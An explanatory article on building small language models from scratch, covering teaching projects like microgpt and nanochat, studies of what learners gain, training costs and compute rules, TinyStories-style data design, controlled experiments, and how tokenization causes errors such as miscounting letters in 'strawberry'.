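# Building a small language model from scratch to learn how language models behave

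## What a language model is and what building one can show

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which have billions of adjustable numbers. A small language model may have a few million, or a few thousand. People build small models to learn how large ones work, and to run experiments that would be too expensive or too hard to interpret on a large one.

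The simplest language model does not need a computer. *LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026) describes workshops at the Australian National University in which participants make one from a children's book with pencil and paper. They draw a grid with a row and a column for every word. For each pair of consecutive words in the book, they add a tally mark in the first word's row and the second word's column. To write new text, they pick a starting word, find its row and roll dice to choose the next word, so that a word with three tallies is three times as likely to come up as a word with one. Then they go to the new word's row and roll again.

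Most of the field's basic vocabulary applies to this grid. A *token* is a piece of text that the model handles as one numbered unit. The grid's tokens are whole words and punctuation marks, but other models use single characters or parts of words. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "empowers", which becomes "em" and "powers". A *parameter*, or weight, is one of the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's output. The grid's parameters are its tallies. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training aims to reduce it. *Sampling* is the dice roll, in which the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is.

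The grid uses only the previous word, which is why its sentences wander. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, neural networks that can use much more of the preceding text. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which compute on each token's position separately.

Turning a transformer into an assistant takes two rounds of training. *Pretraining* starts from random parameters and adjusts them to predict the next token in a large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. If given a question, it may well add three more, as if completing a worksheet. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant by having it imitate example conversations or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to the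 preferred answers. In one of Swift's lessons, the group does a pencil version of reinforcement learning by voting on several generated sentences, then adding one to the tallies behind the winners and subtracting one from the tallies behind the losers. Many textbooks use other names for these terms. Manning's *Understanding Large Language Models*, a publisher's overview of one such book, uses "foundation model" for the base model and "finetuning" for post-training.

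### Teachers and researchers

Teachers build small models so that learners can see every part. The best-known series comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. It includes makemore, which generates text character by character, and nanoGPT, which Willison (2023) put at about 600 lines of Python. The latest in the series is microgpt, a single file of about 200 lines that Karpathy published on February 12, 2026, according to Julio in *Demystifying AI*. Sebastian Raschka's book *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* covers the same ground at greater length. Its companion video course, *Coding LLMs from the Ground Up* (Raschka, 2025), moves from preparing text to attention, the whole network, pretraining and post-training. Stanford University teaches a full course on the subject, CS336. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, has a case study in which readers train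 and test a ChatGPT-style model stage by stage.

Hobbyists also build small language models. Hackaday reported on a workshop called LLM From Scratch that scales nanoGPT down so that it trains in about an hour on a typical computer. In *Tiny Language Model*, Collingridge pursues the more ambitious goal of a model small enough for a person to understand all of it.

Researchers build small models as experiments. Unlike a lesson, which succeeds if the student can follow it, an experiment must be able to contradict what the researchers expect. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) announces a competition that challenges teams to pretrain models efficiently on limited data, partly to bring research on language models closer to research on how people learn language. Other researchers train a network on arithmetic, where they already know the rule, and then look for that rule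 inside the network. Others train two models on texts that differ in one respect and compare how the models behave.

When teachers and hobbyists talk of reverse engineering a language model, they usually mean reproducing a behaviour from known parts. They write the program, train it, and see whether it does what the big models do. Many researchers instead mean working out the mechanism inside a network that has already been trained. Anyone can read every line of microgpt, but after training its behaviour also depends on 4,192 parameters whose values nobody chose, and a person can understand the code without knowing what those parameters do. Collingridge's goal requires both kinds of work.

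### What a rebuild can establish

A rebuild supports four kinds of conclusion, and they need different evidence.

The weakest conclusion that building a model can support is that certain parts are enough for a behaviour. In *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*, a programmer's account of modifying Karpathy's script, Kartones trained it on five-letter words from the novel *Dune*. Of 20 words it then produced, 4 were real words that were not in the training list. So a program can produce valid new words by predicting the next letter and sampling, without a dictionary or hand-written spelling rules. The same method also produced plausible non-words and non-names, which is a first hint about hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible but false statements. Showing that certain parts are enough is a good answer to anyone who insists that a behaviour must need something more, but it leaves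 open whether another system produces the same behaviour in a different way.

A second conclusion is that the behaviour disappears when one part is removed. If Swift's grid always chooses the word with the most tallies instead of using dice, the same starting word leads to the same text every time, apart from ties. The variety came from the sampling. Researchers also do this in trained networks, for example by switching off an attention head, and call it *ablation*. They need to check how the change affects everything else the model does. Erasing the row for "fish" stops the grid from writing about what fish do, but it also stalls every sentence that reaches that word. It would be a mistake to conclude that the row contained the grid's grammar.

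Building a model can also show that a behaviour grows with a given ingredient. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated text around 1950 from letter frequencies, then from pairs of letters, then from longer sequences, and the output looked more and more like English. Swift's participants repeat the exercise with words. When they track two preceding words instead of one, the sentences improve, but there are many more rows to fill in.

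This kind of claim requires a *controlled comparison*, in which the models differ in one respect only. Kartones's two models differed in several, since the larger one had twice the layers, twice the attention heads and three times the training steps. It finished training with a loss of 2.14, against 2.65 for the default model, but the drop cannot be credited to any one of those changes. *Building to Understand* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a better-controlled comparison, made in a workshop for teenagers in Philadelphia. Participants compared outputs, at three temperatures, from models that the researchers had trained on the same scripts from the television series *Friends* for 400, 800 or 1,600 rounds. At any one temperature, differences between the models' outputs are due to the length of training or to chance.

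The hardest conclusion to establish is that the model computes its answer in a particular way. With the grid, this is easy. If "red" has three tallies for "fish" and one for "hen", swapping the two numbers should make "red hen" three times as common as "red fish" and leave every other row unchanged. The prediction is exact, and anyone can test it with a die. A transformer trained on the same book might give the same probabilities, but it has no cell marked "red, fish". Researchers have to find the parts that produce the behaviour, called a *circuit*, explain what each part does, and then alter one and get the change they predicted. Matching outputs is not enough, because a program that looks up sums in a table and one that adds and carries give the same answers for every sum in the table.

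None of this shows by itself that a large model works the same way. Swift says the main lesson of the workshops is that ChatGPT and the hand-built grid do work the same way, which is fair in that both get their numbers from existing text and write by repeated weighted draws. But the insight participants voice most often is that large models are "just" doing probability, without reasoning or understanding, and a grid of word pairs is no evidence for that. It shows that counting is enough to produce "fish fish red one fish two fish". How a transformer arrives at its probabilities when it continues a legal argument is a separate question, because the random draw happens only after those probabilities have been computed.

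Raschka argues that nobody should start by building a Formula 1 car, because building a go-kart still teaches you how the steering and motor work. The comparison holds for the parts of a language model that people design, including the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the attention operation, the loss and the sampling loop. Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, for their teaching tool partly because its architecture resembles that of later models. But the comparison doesn't necessarily apply to what the parameters learn in training, because no engineer specifies that in a small model or a large one. A mechanism found in a small model might also exist in a large one, but someone has to test for it there.

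### Whether building teaches better than reading

People who teach by building are confident that it works. Raschka calls it "probably the best and most efficient way" to learn how language models work. Kartones found that splitting the script into separate modules made it feel less magical, but admits to not having gone through all the mathematics. Hackaday's writer compares reading about models to reading about bowling. The institutional reports offer only slightly stronger evidence. Swift has run the paper activities with about 400 people, who responded warmly, but has not tested what they learned. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) describes an artificial intelligence course at Grambling State University in which students work through nanochat, Karpathy's pipeline from tokenizer to chat assistant. The paper states that nobody measured the outcome.

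The best evidence on what people learn by training a model comes from Finland. Pope and Tedre (2026, *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*) gave first-year computing students a browser tool that trains a transformer of a few million parameters on their own laptops. Before and after the homework, 162 students explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of two misconceptions, that the model had searched the web badly or had mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

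That is a real shift for one week's homework in a course that had not yet covered machine learning. But there was no comparison group, so a good page of text about training data might have worked as well. The students often wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short. This is right about the model on their laptop, but it is a much poorer explanation of why ChatGPT, with its enormous training set, invents a reference. Some of the measured improvement may come from students assuming that what is true of their small model is also true of large ones, which building a small model does not show.

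Morales-Navarro and colleagues studied a smaller group, sixteen teenagers, more closely. The teenagers assembled data sets of roughly 21,000 to 226,000 tokens for recipes, song lyrics, film scripts and other texts, and the researchers trained the models overnight. The teenagers came to talk sensibly about data as something people design and about weights that training adjusts. Several also said, wrongly, that the model searches its training text for an answer or gives the average one. The same person could hold a sound idea and a wrong one together, as did one who said the model condenses its data and also searches it. The team did not count how common each idea was. The week also included explicit lessons on neurons and temperature, so it is hard to say what building the models contributed.

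Randomised trials have tested only activities related to building a model, and their results disagree. Cho and colleagues assigned 90 non-experts to an interactive display of a working GPT-2, a blog post or a video series. The display group got 73.3% of a seven-question quiz right, significantly more than either of the other groups. They took the quiz straight after the session, and the final sample left out 38 people who had failed checks on attention or engagement. The most useful finding may be that the video group rated their own understanding about as high as the display group did but scored lower. If people misjudge their learning by that much, enthusiastic reports from people who have built a model are weaker evidence than they seem.

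In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, with less encouraging results. They gave 605 adults an interactive tutorial on one of four AI topics, a PDF version of it, or nothing. After adjusting for earlier scores, they found no significant difference between the three groups on the test, and on the language-model topic all three showed some declines. On another topic, the group given no tutorial still improved, from 46% to 58%. In a study that measures only one group before and after, as the Finnish one did, this kind of improvement could be mistaken for an effect of the teaching.

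A third trial is less directly relevant because its participants did not build anything. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had 141 adults act out the stages of training by choosing next tokens and preferred answers, while 133 watched a video on the history of AI. The first group rated their own AI literacy higher, 55.2 against 51.4 on a ten-item questionnaire, and had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive chatbot. The higher self-ratings did not account for this resistance. The history video was a weak comparison for a lesson on training.

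None of these teams had one group build a model and another read a good chapter on the same material, then compared the two groups on the same test. The claim that people learn more by building than by reading therefore still rests on testimony, with some support from the Finnish students and the GPT-2 display.

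## Choosing the question, the text and the size of the model

Watching a model learn to predict letters takes a few thousand parameters and a list of names. Testing whether a model can distinguish two characters in a story takes a few million parameters and training stories with two characters. Studying general knowledge takes hundreds of millions of parameters and billions of tokens of web text.

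The training text has to suit the question before the model's size matters, because a model learns only what helps it predict that text. *GuppyLM*, a model that plays a fish called Guppy, learned from 60,000 synthetic conversations about tank life. Notebookcheck, which dates its release to April 6, 2026, describes it as a demonstration that a language model need not be mysterious. It works well for that purpose, but its conversations don't cover money or politics, so researchers could not use it to study how models pick up political opinions, even if they added parameters.

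### What different sizes cost

The smallest build here is microgpt, which trains on 32,000 names in about a minute, according to *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, an online guide to the script. In *microgpt*, Karpathy calls everything that larger systems add "just efficiency". That is a fair description of the algorithm, but efficiency makes it practical to train larger models on more text, and most of the abilities people want to study appear only in those models.

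The smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is a common choice for research. Willison (2024) describes Karpathy's instructions for training it on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that this took 45 minutes in 2024 on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). The first version of nanochat was larger, at 561 million parameters. Willison's *nanochat* (2025) reports that Karpathy suggested renting eight H100s for four hours at about $24 an hour.

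| Model | Parameters | Text | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 4,192 | 32,000 names | Laptop | About 1 minute | Almost nothing |
| GuppyLM | 8.7 million | 60,000 synthetic conversations | One GPU | About 5 minutes | Under $1 |
| GPT-2 small, 2024 rebuild | 124 million | 10 billion tokens of web text | Eight H100s | 45 minutes | About $18 |
| nanochat, October 2025 | 561 million | About 11 billion tokens of web text | Eight H100s | 4 hours | About $100 |
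| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | Over 15 trillion tokens | Large GPU cluster | Roughly 400,000 GPU hours (estimate) | Over $1 million (estimate) |

The costs for GuppyLM and GPT-2 small assume $3 per GPU hour. The estimates for Meta's Llama-3 8B come from the compute rule below and are probably too low, because keeping thousands of GPUs busy is harder than keeping eight busy. Researchers who need a model with several billion parameters usually study one that someone else has trained.

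A small model can be trained without renting a data-centre machine. *MicroMe-125M*, which has about 130 million parameters, was trained on 3 billion tokens with a single laptop GPU. Its developer warns that it produces confident but false statements.

### From parameters and tokens to GPU hours

A short rule gives the amount of calculation that pretraining needs:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

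An operation is one addition or multiplication. To process a token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. It then takes about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens in the attention layers, so it gives too low a figure for very long passages.

For the number of tokens, a common rule of thumb is 20 per parameter, from a 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla. With nanochat's 561 million parameters, that makes 11.2 billion tokens:

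6 × 561 million × 11.2 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

How long this takes depends on the speed that GPUs reach in practice. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a file of notes on record runs, lists a run that performed 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations in 10,949 seconds on eight H100s, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations take about 21 GPU hours, or a little over two and a half hours on eight GPUs, and cost about $64. The October 2025 version took four hours on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU hours, partly because that time included the training that turned the base model into a chat assistant.

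If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computation to train. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is not fixed. In nanochat's experiments, the best ratio for a given amount of computation is now 10.5, not counting the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on far more, nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. That makes sense for a model that millions of people will use, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one.

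### How cheap GPT-2 has become

In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with about 1.6 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU chips. The training took 168 hours and cost roughly $43,000. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) has a leaderboard for how quickly a model trained on eight H100 GPUs can beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests.

| Date | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
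| 2019 | 168 | About $43,000 | OpenAI's original |
| January 29, 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | First nanochat entry |
| February 2 | 2.91 | $70 | Less precise, faster arithmetic |
| February 5 | 2.76 | $66 | More text per training step |
| March 4 | 2.02 | $48 | A different text collection, ClimbMix |
| March 9 | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |
| March 14 | 1.65 | $40 | More changes found by an AI agent |

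RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary of the code, still listed 1.65 hours as the latest entry on June 21. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* gives that run a CORE score of 0.2626. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the January run was 600 times cheaper than training the original GPT-2. At $40, a run is over a thousand times cheaper. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy attributes the lower cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. The largest single gain of 2026 came from changing the training text, after three other text collections had made the results worse.

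Matching GPT-2 here means matching its combined CORE score. A 2026 model that does so was trained on different text and may differ from GPT-2 in anything that CORE does not test.

A separate race is to train a small model to the level of the 2024 rebuild of GPT-2 small in the shortest time. The record fell from 45 minutes to about 3 by January 2025. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that an automated system cut it from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 in June 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats the race as evidence of how much AI agents contribute to research compared with people. The fastest recipes are not always best for an experiment, because they depend on many special changes to the network and its training, some of which may not work at larger sizes. A researcher who wants results comparable with other people's may prefer the plain,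 slower GPT-2.

### Narrowing the text

Another way to get more out of a small model is to give it less to learn. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) started from the fact that models of about 125 million parameters, trained on ordinary text, could rarely produce more than a few coherent words. Either English was too hard for models of that size, or the training text was too varied. A model trained on Wikipedia has to store a huge number of facts as well as learn how sentences work. Quanta Magazine reports that Eldan had the idea of using simpler text after reading a story to his daughter.

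Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Without further constraints, the models kept writing much the same story, even at a high temperature. To vary the stories, the researchers compiled a list of about 1,500 simple words and required each story to include a random verb, noun and adjective from it, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient". They also asked for random features, such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. In a second version of the data set, each story follows a set of instructions, so that a model can learn to write stories as instructed.

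Most of the models Eldan and Li trained on these stories had between 1 million and 35 million parameters, and each took at most 30 hours to train on one V100, an older Nvidia GPU. To grade a model, they gave it the openings of about 50 stories and had it write ten endings for each. GPT-4 then marked the endings out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening, as if a pupil had written them. It also marked the models trained with instructions on how well they followed them.

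The researchers varied the number of layers and the width, meaning how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. These are some of the average marks:

| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 2 layers | 4.3 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Width 64, 12 layers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Width 128, 2 layers | 6.4 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Width 128, 12 layers | 7.3 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
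| Width 768, 1 layer | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Width 768, 2 layers | 8.0 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.6 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 | – |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 |

Even narrow models wrote with passable grammar, but consistency needed more width or more layers, and the largest models were still well short of GPT-4 in creativity. Eldan and Li report that consistency appears between widths 64 and 128. That holds for the 12-layer models, but two-layer models still scored only 4.8 for consistency at width 128, so the threshold also depends on depth.

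Depth mattered most for following instructions. The model with one layer of width 768 scored 5.8, and adding a second layer raised its score to 8.0. The 12-layer model of width 128 scored 6.9 with far fewer parameters than the one-layer model.

Results on individual prompts fit the same pattern. In one prompt, Alice and Jack meet a girl who introduces herself as Jane and asks their names. A four-layer model with 33 million parameters continued with "I'm Alice and this is Jack", while a one-layer model with 21 million parameters had Jack reply that he was Jane. The one-layer model got every prompt of this kind wrong, though it got some everyday facts right. The models of width 64 sometimes kept track of the story but got every fact wrong. Eldan and Li suggest that knowing facts depends more on width, and keeping track of context more on depth. This is a reasonable reading of a handful of prompts,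 but widening or deepening a network also adds parameters, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of width and depth.

The comparison with GPT-2 also needs care because the small models, unlike GPT-2, were writing the kind of story they had trained on. GPT-4, which graded the output, had helped to write the training stories and may favour its own style. Its marks are more reliable for comparing one TinyStories model with another. Anyone can see from the samples that a few million parameters are enough for coherent English on a narrow subject, so this main result does not depend on the marks.

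In 2025, Finke and colleagues released SimpleStories, a successor to TinyStories with two million stories in English and two million in Japanese. They controlled the content of each request more precisely to get more varied stories. They found that models learned more from SimpleStories than from the same amount of TinyStories text, and were easier to interpret.

The BabyLM competition limits training text to 100 million words but does not restrict its subject matter. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) compares 100 million tokens to the amount of language a 13-year-old has encountered. The best of the 31 entries in the 2024 round was a model trained both to predict the next token and to fill in missing ones. The organisers found that entries using more computing power tended to score higher. Because a team can train a model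 on the same text many times, limiting the amount of text did not by itself make the comparison fair, so the organisers capped training at ten passes through the text for 2025.

### Designing a controlled comparison

To test whether a certain kind of sentence in the training text causes a certain behaviour, a researcher needs two models whose training text differs only in those sentences. The network, the tokenizer, the total number of tokens and the training settings all have to match. A tool like nanochat can make it hard to change only one thing, because its depth setting also changes the network's width and the length of training.

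Both models should also start from the same random seed, the number that determines their starting parameters, and be trained on the shared text in the same order. Karpathy found that shuffling nanochat's text differently changed the results, even though the documents had already been thoroughly mixed, and that the default order was one of those that happened to give worse results.

Using the same seed for two runs does not remove chance from the comparison, because a small change early in training can make the runs diverge. For the March 4 nanochat record, Karpathy ran the same command seven times, and the CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Four of the seven runs beat GPT-2. The first three leaderboard entries scored 0.2585, 0.2578 and 0.2602, so they differ by much less than the identical runs did.

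This is why a comparison needs several seeds, with the same seeds used for each version. Going by the spread of Karpathy's seven runs, a researcher would need five or six runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 in CORE, and about a hundred for a difference of 0.002. A less noisy measure helps, and Karpathy recommends the loss on text held back from training, but that works only when both models are tested on the same text.

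Renduchintala and Bhatia's study is a good example of the design and of what is lost when an experiment isn't repeated. Language models handle most English grammar well but do very badly on a few constructions, some of which remain hard even for models trained on trillions of tokens. The researchers asked whether the network cannot learn these constructions or sees too few examples of them.

They measured grammar with BLiMP, a test of 67 sentence patterns. Each test item pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and the model is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. One pattern tests whether "only" is in a position that allows the word "ever". English allows "Only the boy that Ann knows has ever won" but not "The boy that only Ann knows has ever won". A GPT-2 small trained on 100 million tokens of FineWeb chose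 correctly in 20.9% of such pairs. It scored below 50% on nine of the 67 patterns.

For each of the nine, Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a new model after replacing 1% of the text with synthetic documents that contained the pattern, which kept the total at 100 million tokens. The 1 million new tokens included only about 3,000 sentences with the pattern, scattered through ordinary-looking prose. They also trained a model with 1% random synthetic text to check whether synthetic text alone would change the scores.

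Accuracy rose on eight of the nine patterns, though it stayed below 50% on two of those eight. It rose from 20.9% to 69.4% on the "only" pattern, and from 37.2% to 78.9% on a pattern with sentences such as "It's herself that Mary blamed". Accuracy did not improve on the ninth pattern, which tests whether a model picks "themselves" over "herself" in sentences like "The girls who met Alice hurt themselves", where another noun is closer to the pronoun.

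The researchers report these gains against the original model. The model trained with random synthetic text is a better comparison, since it differs from the others only in what the synthetic text contained. Against that model, the eight gains range from 17 to 52 points. Patterns chosen for their very low scores might well do better on a second run by chance alone, but the random-text model showed no such improvement, and its average on the nine patterns was slightly lower than the original's.

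Even so, random text changed some scores by as much as 11 points, and with one reported score per condition, we can't tell how much of that was chance. The same problem affects Renduchintala and Bhatia's test of replacing smaller amounts of text. Replacing 0.01% of the text raised the score on the "only" pattern to 41.9%, but replacing 0.1% raised it to just 31.0%. They suspect a complicated interaction with the rest of the text, but ordinary variation between runs would explain the result just as well.

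The large gains are unlikely to be due to luck, and they show that this network can learn most of these patterns when the text contains enough examples. They don't show why much larger models fail, which the study did not test. The researchers point out that their model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 on the "herself" pattern, by 78.9% to 49.6%. But their model had the advantage of training on extra text that they had written from templates for the same patterns as the test.

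Training all eleven models with five seeds each would have cost only around $140. Each model trained on its 100 million tokens 20 times, which comes to about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations by the compute rule. At nanochat's speed, that takes less than one GPU hour, or about $2.50.

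## Cutting text into tokens, and the mistakes that follow from it

Models in a controlled comparison need the same tokenizer because it determines what the network receives. Each token's number comes from a fixed list, the *vocabulary*. The network uses that number to look up a row of parameters, called an *embedding*, and receives no other information about the token.

The simplest tokenizers give every character a number. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) describes one for a file of Shakespeare, which needs only 65 numbers. It can't encode characters that don't appear in the file, such as emoji. Using bytes solves this, since computers store every character as one to four bytes and a byte has only 256 possible values. But bytes, like characters, produce long sequences, and a transformer can handle only a limited number of tokens at once.

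Most large models use *byte pair encoding*, which gives frequent sequences a number of their own. The algorithm starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. With "banana bandana" as the whole training text, and an underscore for the space, three merges go like this:

| Merge | Text as tokens | Number of tokens |
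|---|---|---|
| None yet | b a n a n a _ b a n d a n a | 14 |
| a + n (4 times) | b an an a _ b an d an a | 10 |
| b + an (2 times) | ban an a _ ban d an a | 8 |
| an + a (2 times) | ban ana _ ban d ana | 6 |

At the second merge, "b + an" and "an + a" were equally frequent, so the program merged the pair that came first in the text. The vocabulary has grown from five entries to eight. To tokenize new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order, so "band" becomes "ban" and "d". The pieces depend only on frequency, and any match with syllables or word parts is a by-product.

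A larger vocabulary makes sequences shorter, so more text fits in the model's context window and the model needs fewer steps to write an answer. But the model has to choose among more options at each step, and the rarest tokens appear too seldom in training for it to learn much about them. Each vocabulary entry also needs its own embedding, which adds parameters. GPT-2 has 50,257 entries, and its smallest version stores 768 numbers for each, which comes to 39 million of its 124 million parameters. A model with 5 million parameters needs a much smaller vocabulary.

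Vocabulary size also makes it hard to compare models by their loss. Loss per token favours small vocabularies, because it is easier to predict a token from fewer options. Many researchers, and Karpathy's nanochat, therefore use bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the number of bytes in the text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this measure isn't neutral either. Suppose a model has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. With the 65,536-entry nanochat tokenizer that a developer tested in burtenshaw's *Tokenizer Thread*, its loss is 16 bits per token. Each token covers 4.86 bytes of English web text on average, so the model scores 3.3 bits per byte. A model that reads single bytes and gives each the same probability scores 8.

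Training may remove much of this head start. But Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at trained models with the same design and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and the task score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, so a lower figure was at best weak evidence that a model would do better.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

nanochat's tokenizer cuts "pollocks" into "poll" and "ocks". Like most tokenizers, it keeps a space together with the word that follows, so "poll" after a space is a different token with a different number. Nothing about the two numbers indicates that both tokens stand for the same four letters. The model can learn this only from text that happens to reveal it, such as spelling lessons, rhymes and typing errors.

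According to the essay *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, GPT-4o receives "strawberry", with the space before it, as token 101830. To give the number of r's as its next token, the model must recall which letters the token stands for, find the r's, and count them. It has to do this in one pass through a fixed number of layers, without writing out any steps. In the discussion below the essay, a reader reports that even the older GPT-3.5 got the count right when told to work through it explicitly.

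Karpathy taught nanochat to do this with a task called SpellingBee. A program writes thousands of conversations in which a user asks how many times a letter occurs in a word, and the model learns to imitate the answers. Each answer first repeats the word and spells it out, separated by commas. It then lists the letters on numbered lines and compares each with the letter the user asked about. Whenever a letter matches, the line records a hit and the new count. For the letter "r" in "strawberry", the count reaches 1 at the third letter, 2 at the eighth and 3 at the ninth, and the final answer only has to copy the last count.

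Spelling is the hard part, because the model has to know the letters in every token. Large models learn this from ordinary text, but a small one needs far more practice, so Karpathy added a task called SimpleSpelling that only practices spelling. He also left out the space before each letter in the numbered list, because "r" with a space before it is a different token from "r" alone.

The method works because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more, the model has to spread the work over several tokens and write out each intermediate result so that later steps can use it. Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long workings before they answer, rely on the same principle.

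After counting, the model writes that it will double-check the result, then runs a line of Python. Karpathy admits that this is staged. None of the examples contains a mistake, so the two counts always agree, and the model gets no practice in noticing or correcting errors. It learns to write "double check" because those words come next in the examples. Such a phrase alone is not evidence that any language model has checked its work.

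A large model can also learn to count letters without writing out the steps. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for the number of r's in each of 7,790 words, and it got 15.25% of them wrong. After they trained it on another 7,790 words paired with the right counts, the error rate fell to 0.74%. Errors in counting m's also fell, from 11.8% to 1.6%, but errors in counting a's barely changed, at about 13%. The model had evidently learned something general about counting letters, though this did not help with every letter.

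### How current models do on letter tasks

In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could at last count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) reports that users then tried "cranberry", which also has three. ChatGPT counted one r for one user and two for the reporter, who was using GPT-5.5. The reporter suspects that OpenAI fixed the answer only for "strawberry". It is just as likely that the model learned the answer from its training data, since people have discussed the question widely online.

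Systematic tests show how much writing out the steps helps. One task in *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is to reconstruct a text from a log of keystrokes. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which answer directly, never succeeded, while the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 got 100% and 94% right. However, GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per answer on the keystroke tasks, compared with 22 for GPT-4. On ciphers, GPT-5 used about 10,000 tokens per answer and still got only 40% exactly right.

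Smaller models do worse at counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested several small open models and found that their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the options.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and examined the tokenizer's role in their errors. When the models gave the length of an English word without reasoning first, they were right 97.7% of the time if the word was a single token, but 46.2% of the time if it took six or more. Gemma 4, for example, counted 11 letters in the 10-letter word "undeclared", which its tokenizer cuts into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

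Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so this decline does not isolate the effect of tokenization. The researchers' comparison of English words with random strings of the same lengths is more convincing. Tokenizers split the random strings into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters instead of 3.2, which exposes more of the individual letters. Only 25 of the 197 comparisons across the tasks showed a significant difference, but in 23 of those the models did better on the random strings.

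Reasoning before answering did not always help. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. The best model scored 6.75% on the hardest task, which was to copy out the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words.

### Numbers

Byte pair encoding splits numbers by frequency too. Karpathy and Turgutlu show that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps 127 whole but cuts 677 and 804 into two tokens each. For 2020 + 1, GPT-3 received "2020" as one token but had to produce the answer as two, "20" and "21". The model could not simply learn to add digits and carry, because a digit might be its own token in one number and part of a longer token in another.

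Many newer tokenizers split numbers by a rule instead. Some give every digit its own token, so a model needs to learn only 100 sums of two digits. Others, including GPT-4's, use groups of up to three digits. This takes fewer tokens per number, but there are a million pairs of three-digit groups. Where the grouping starts also matters. GPT-4's tokenizer starts from the left and cuts 1337 into "133" and "7" (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). To add 963, the model has to combine the "7" with the last digit of "963", and "133" with the other two. Starting from the right gives "1" and "337", and the "337" lines up with "963".

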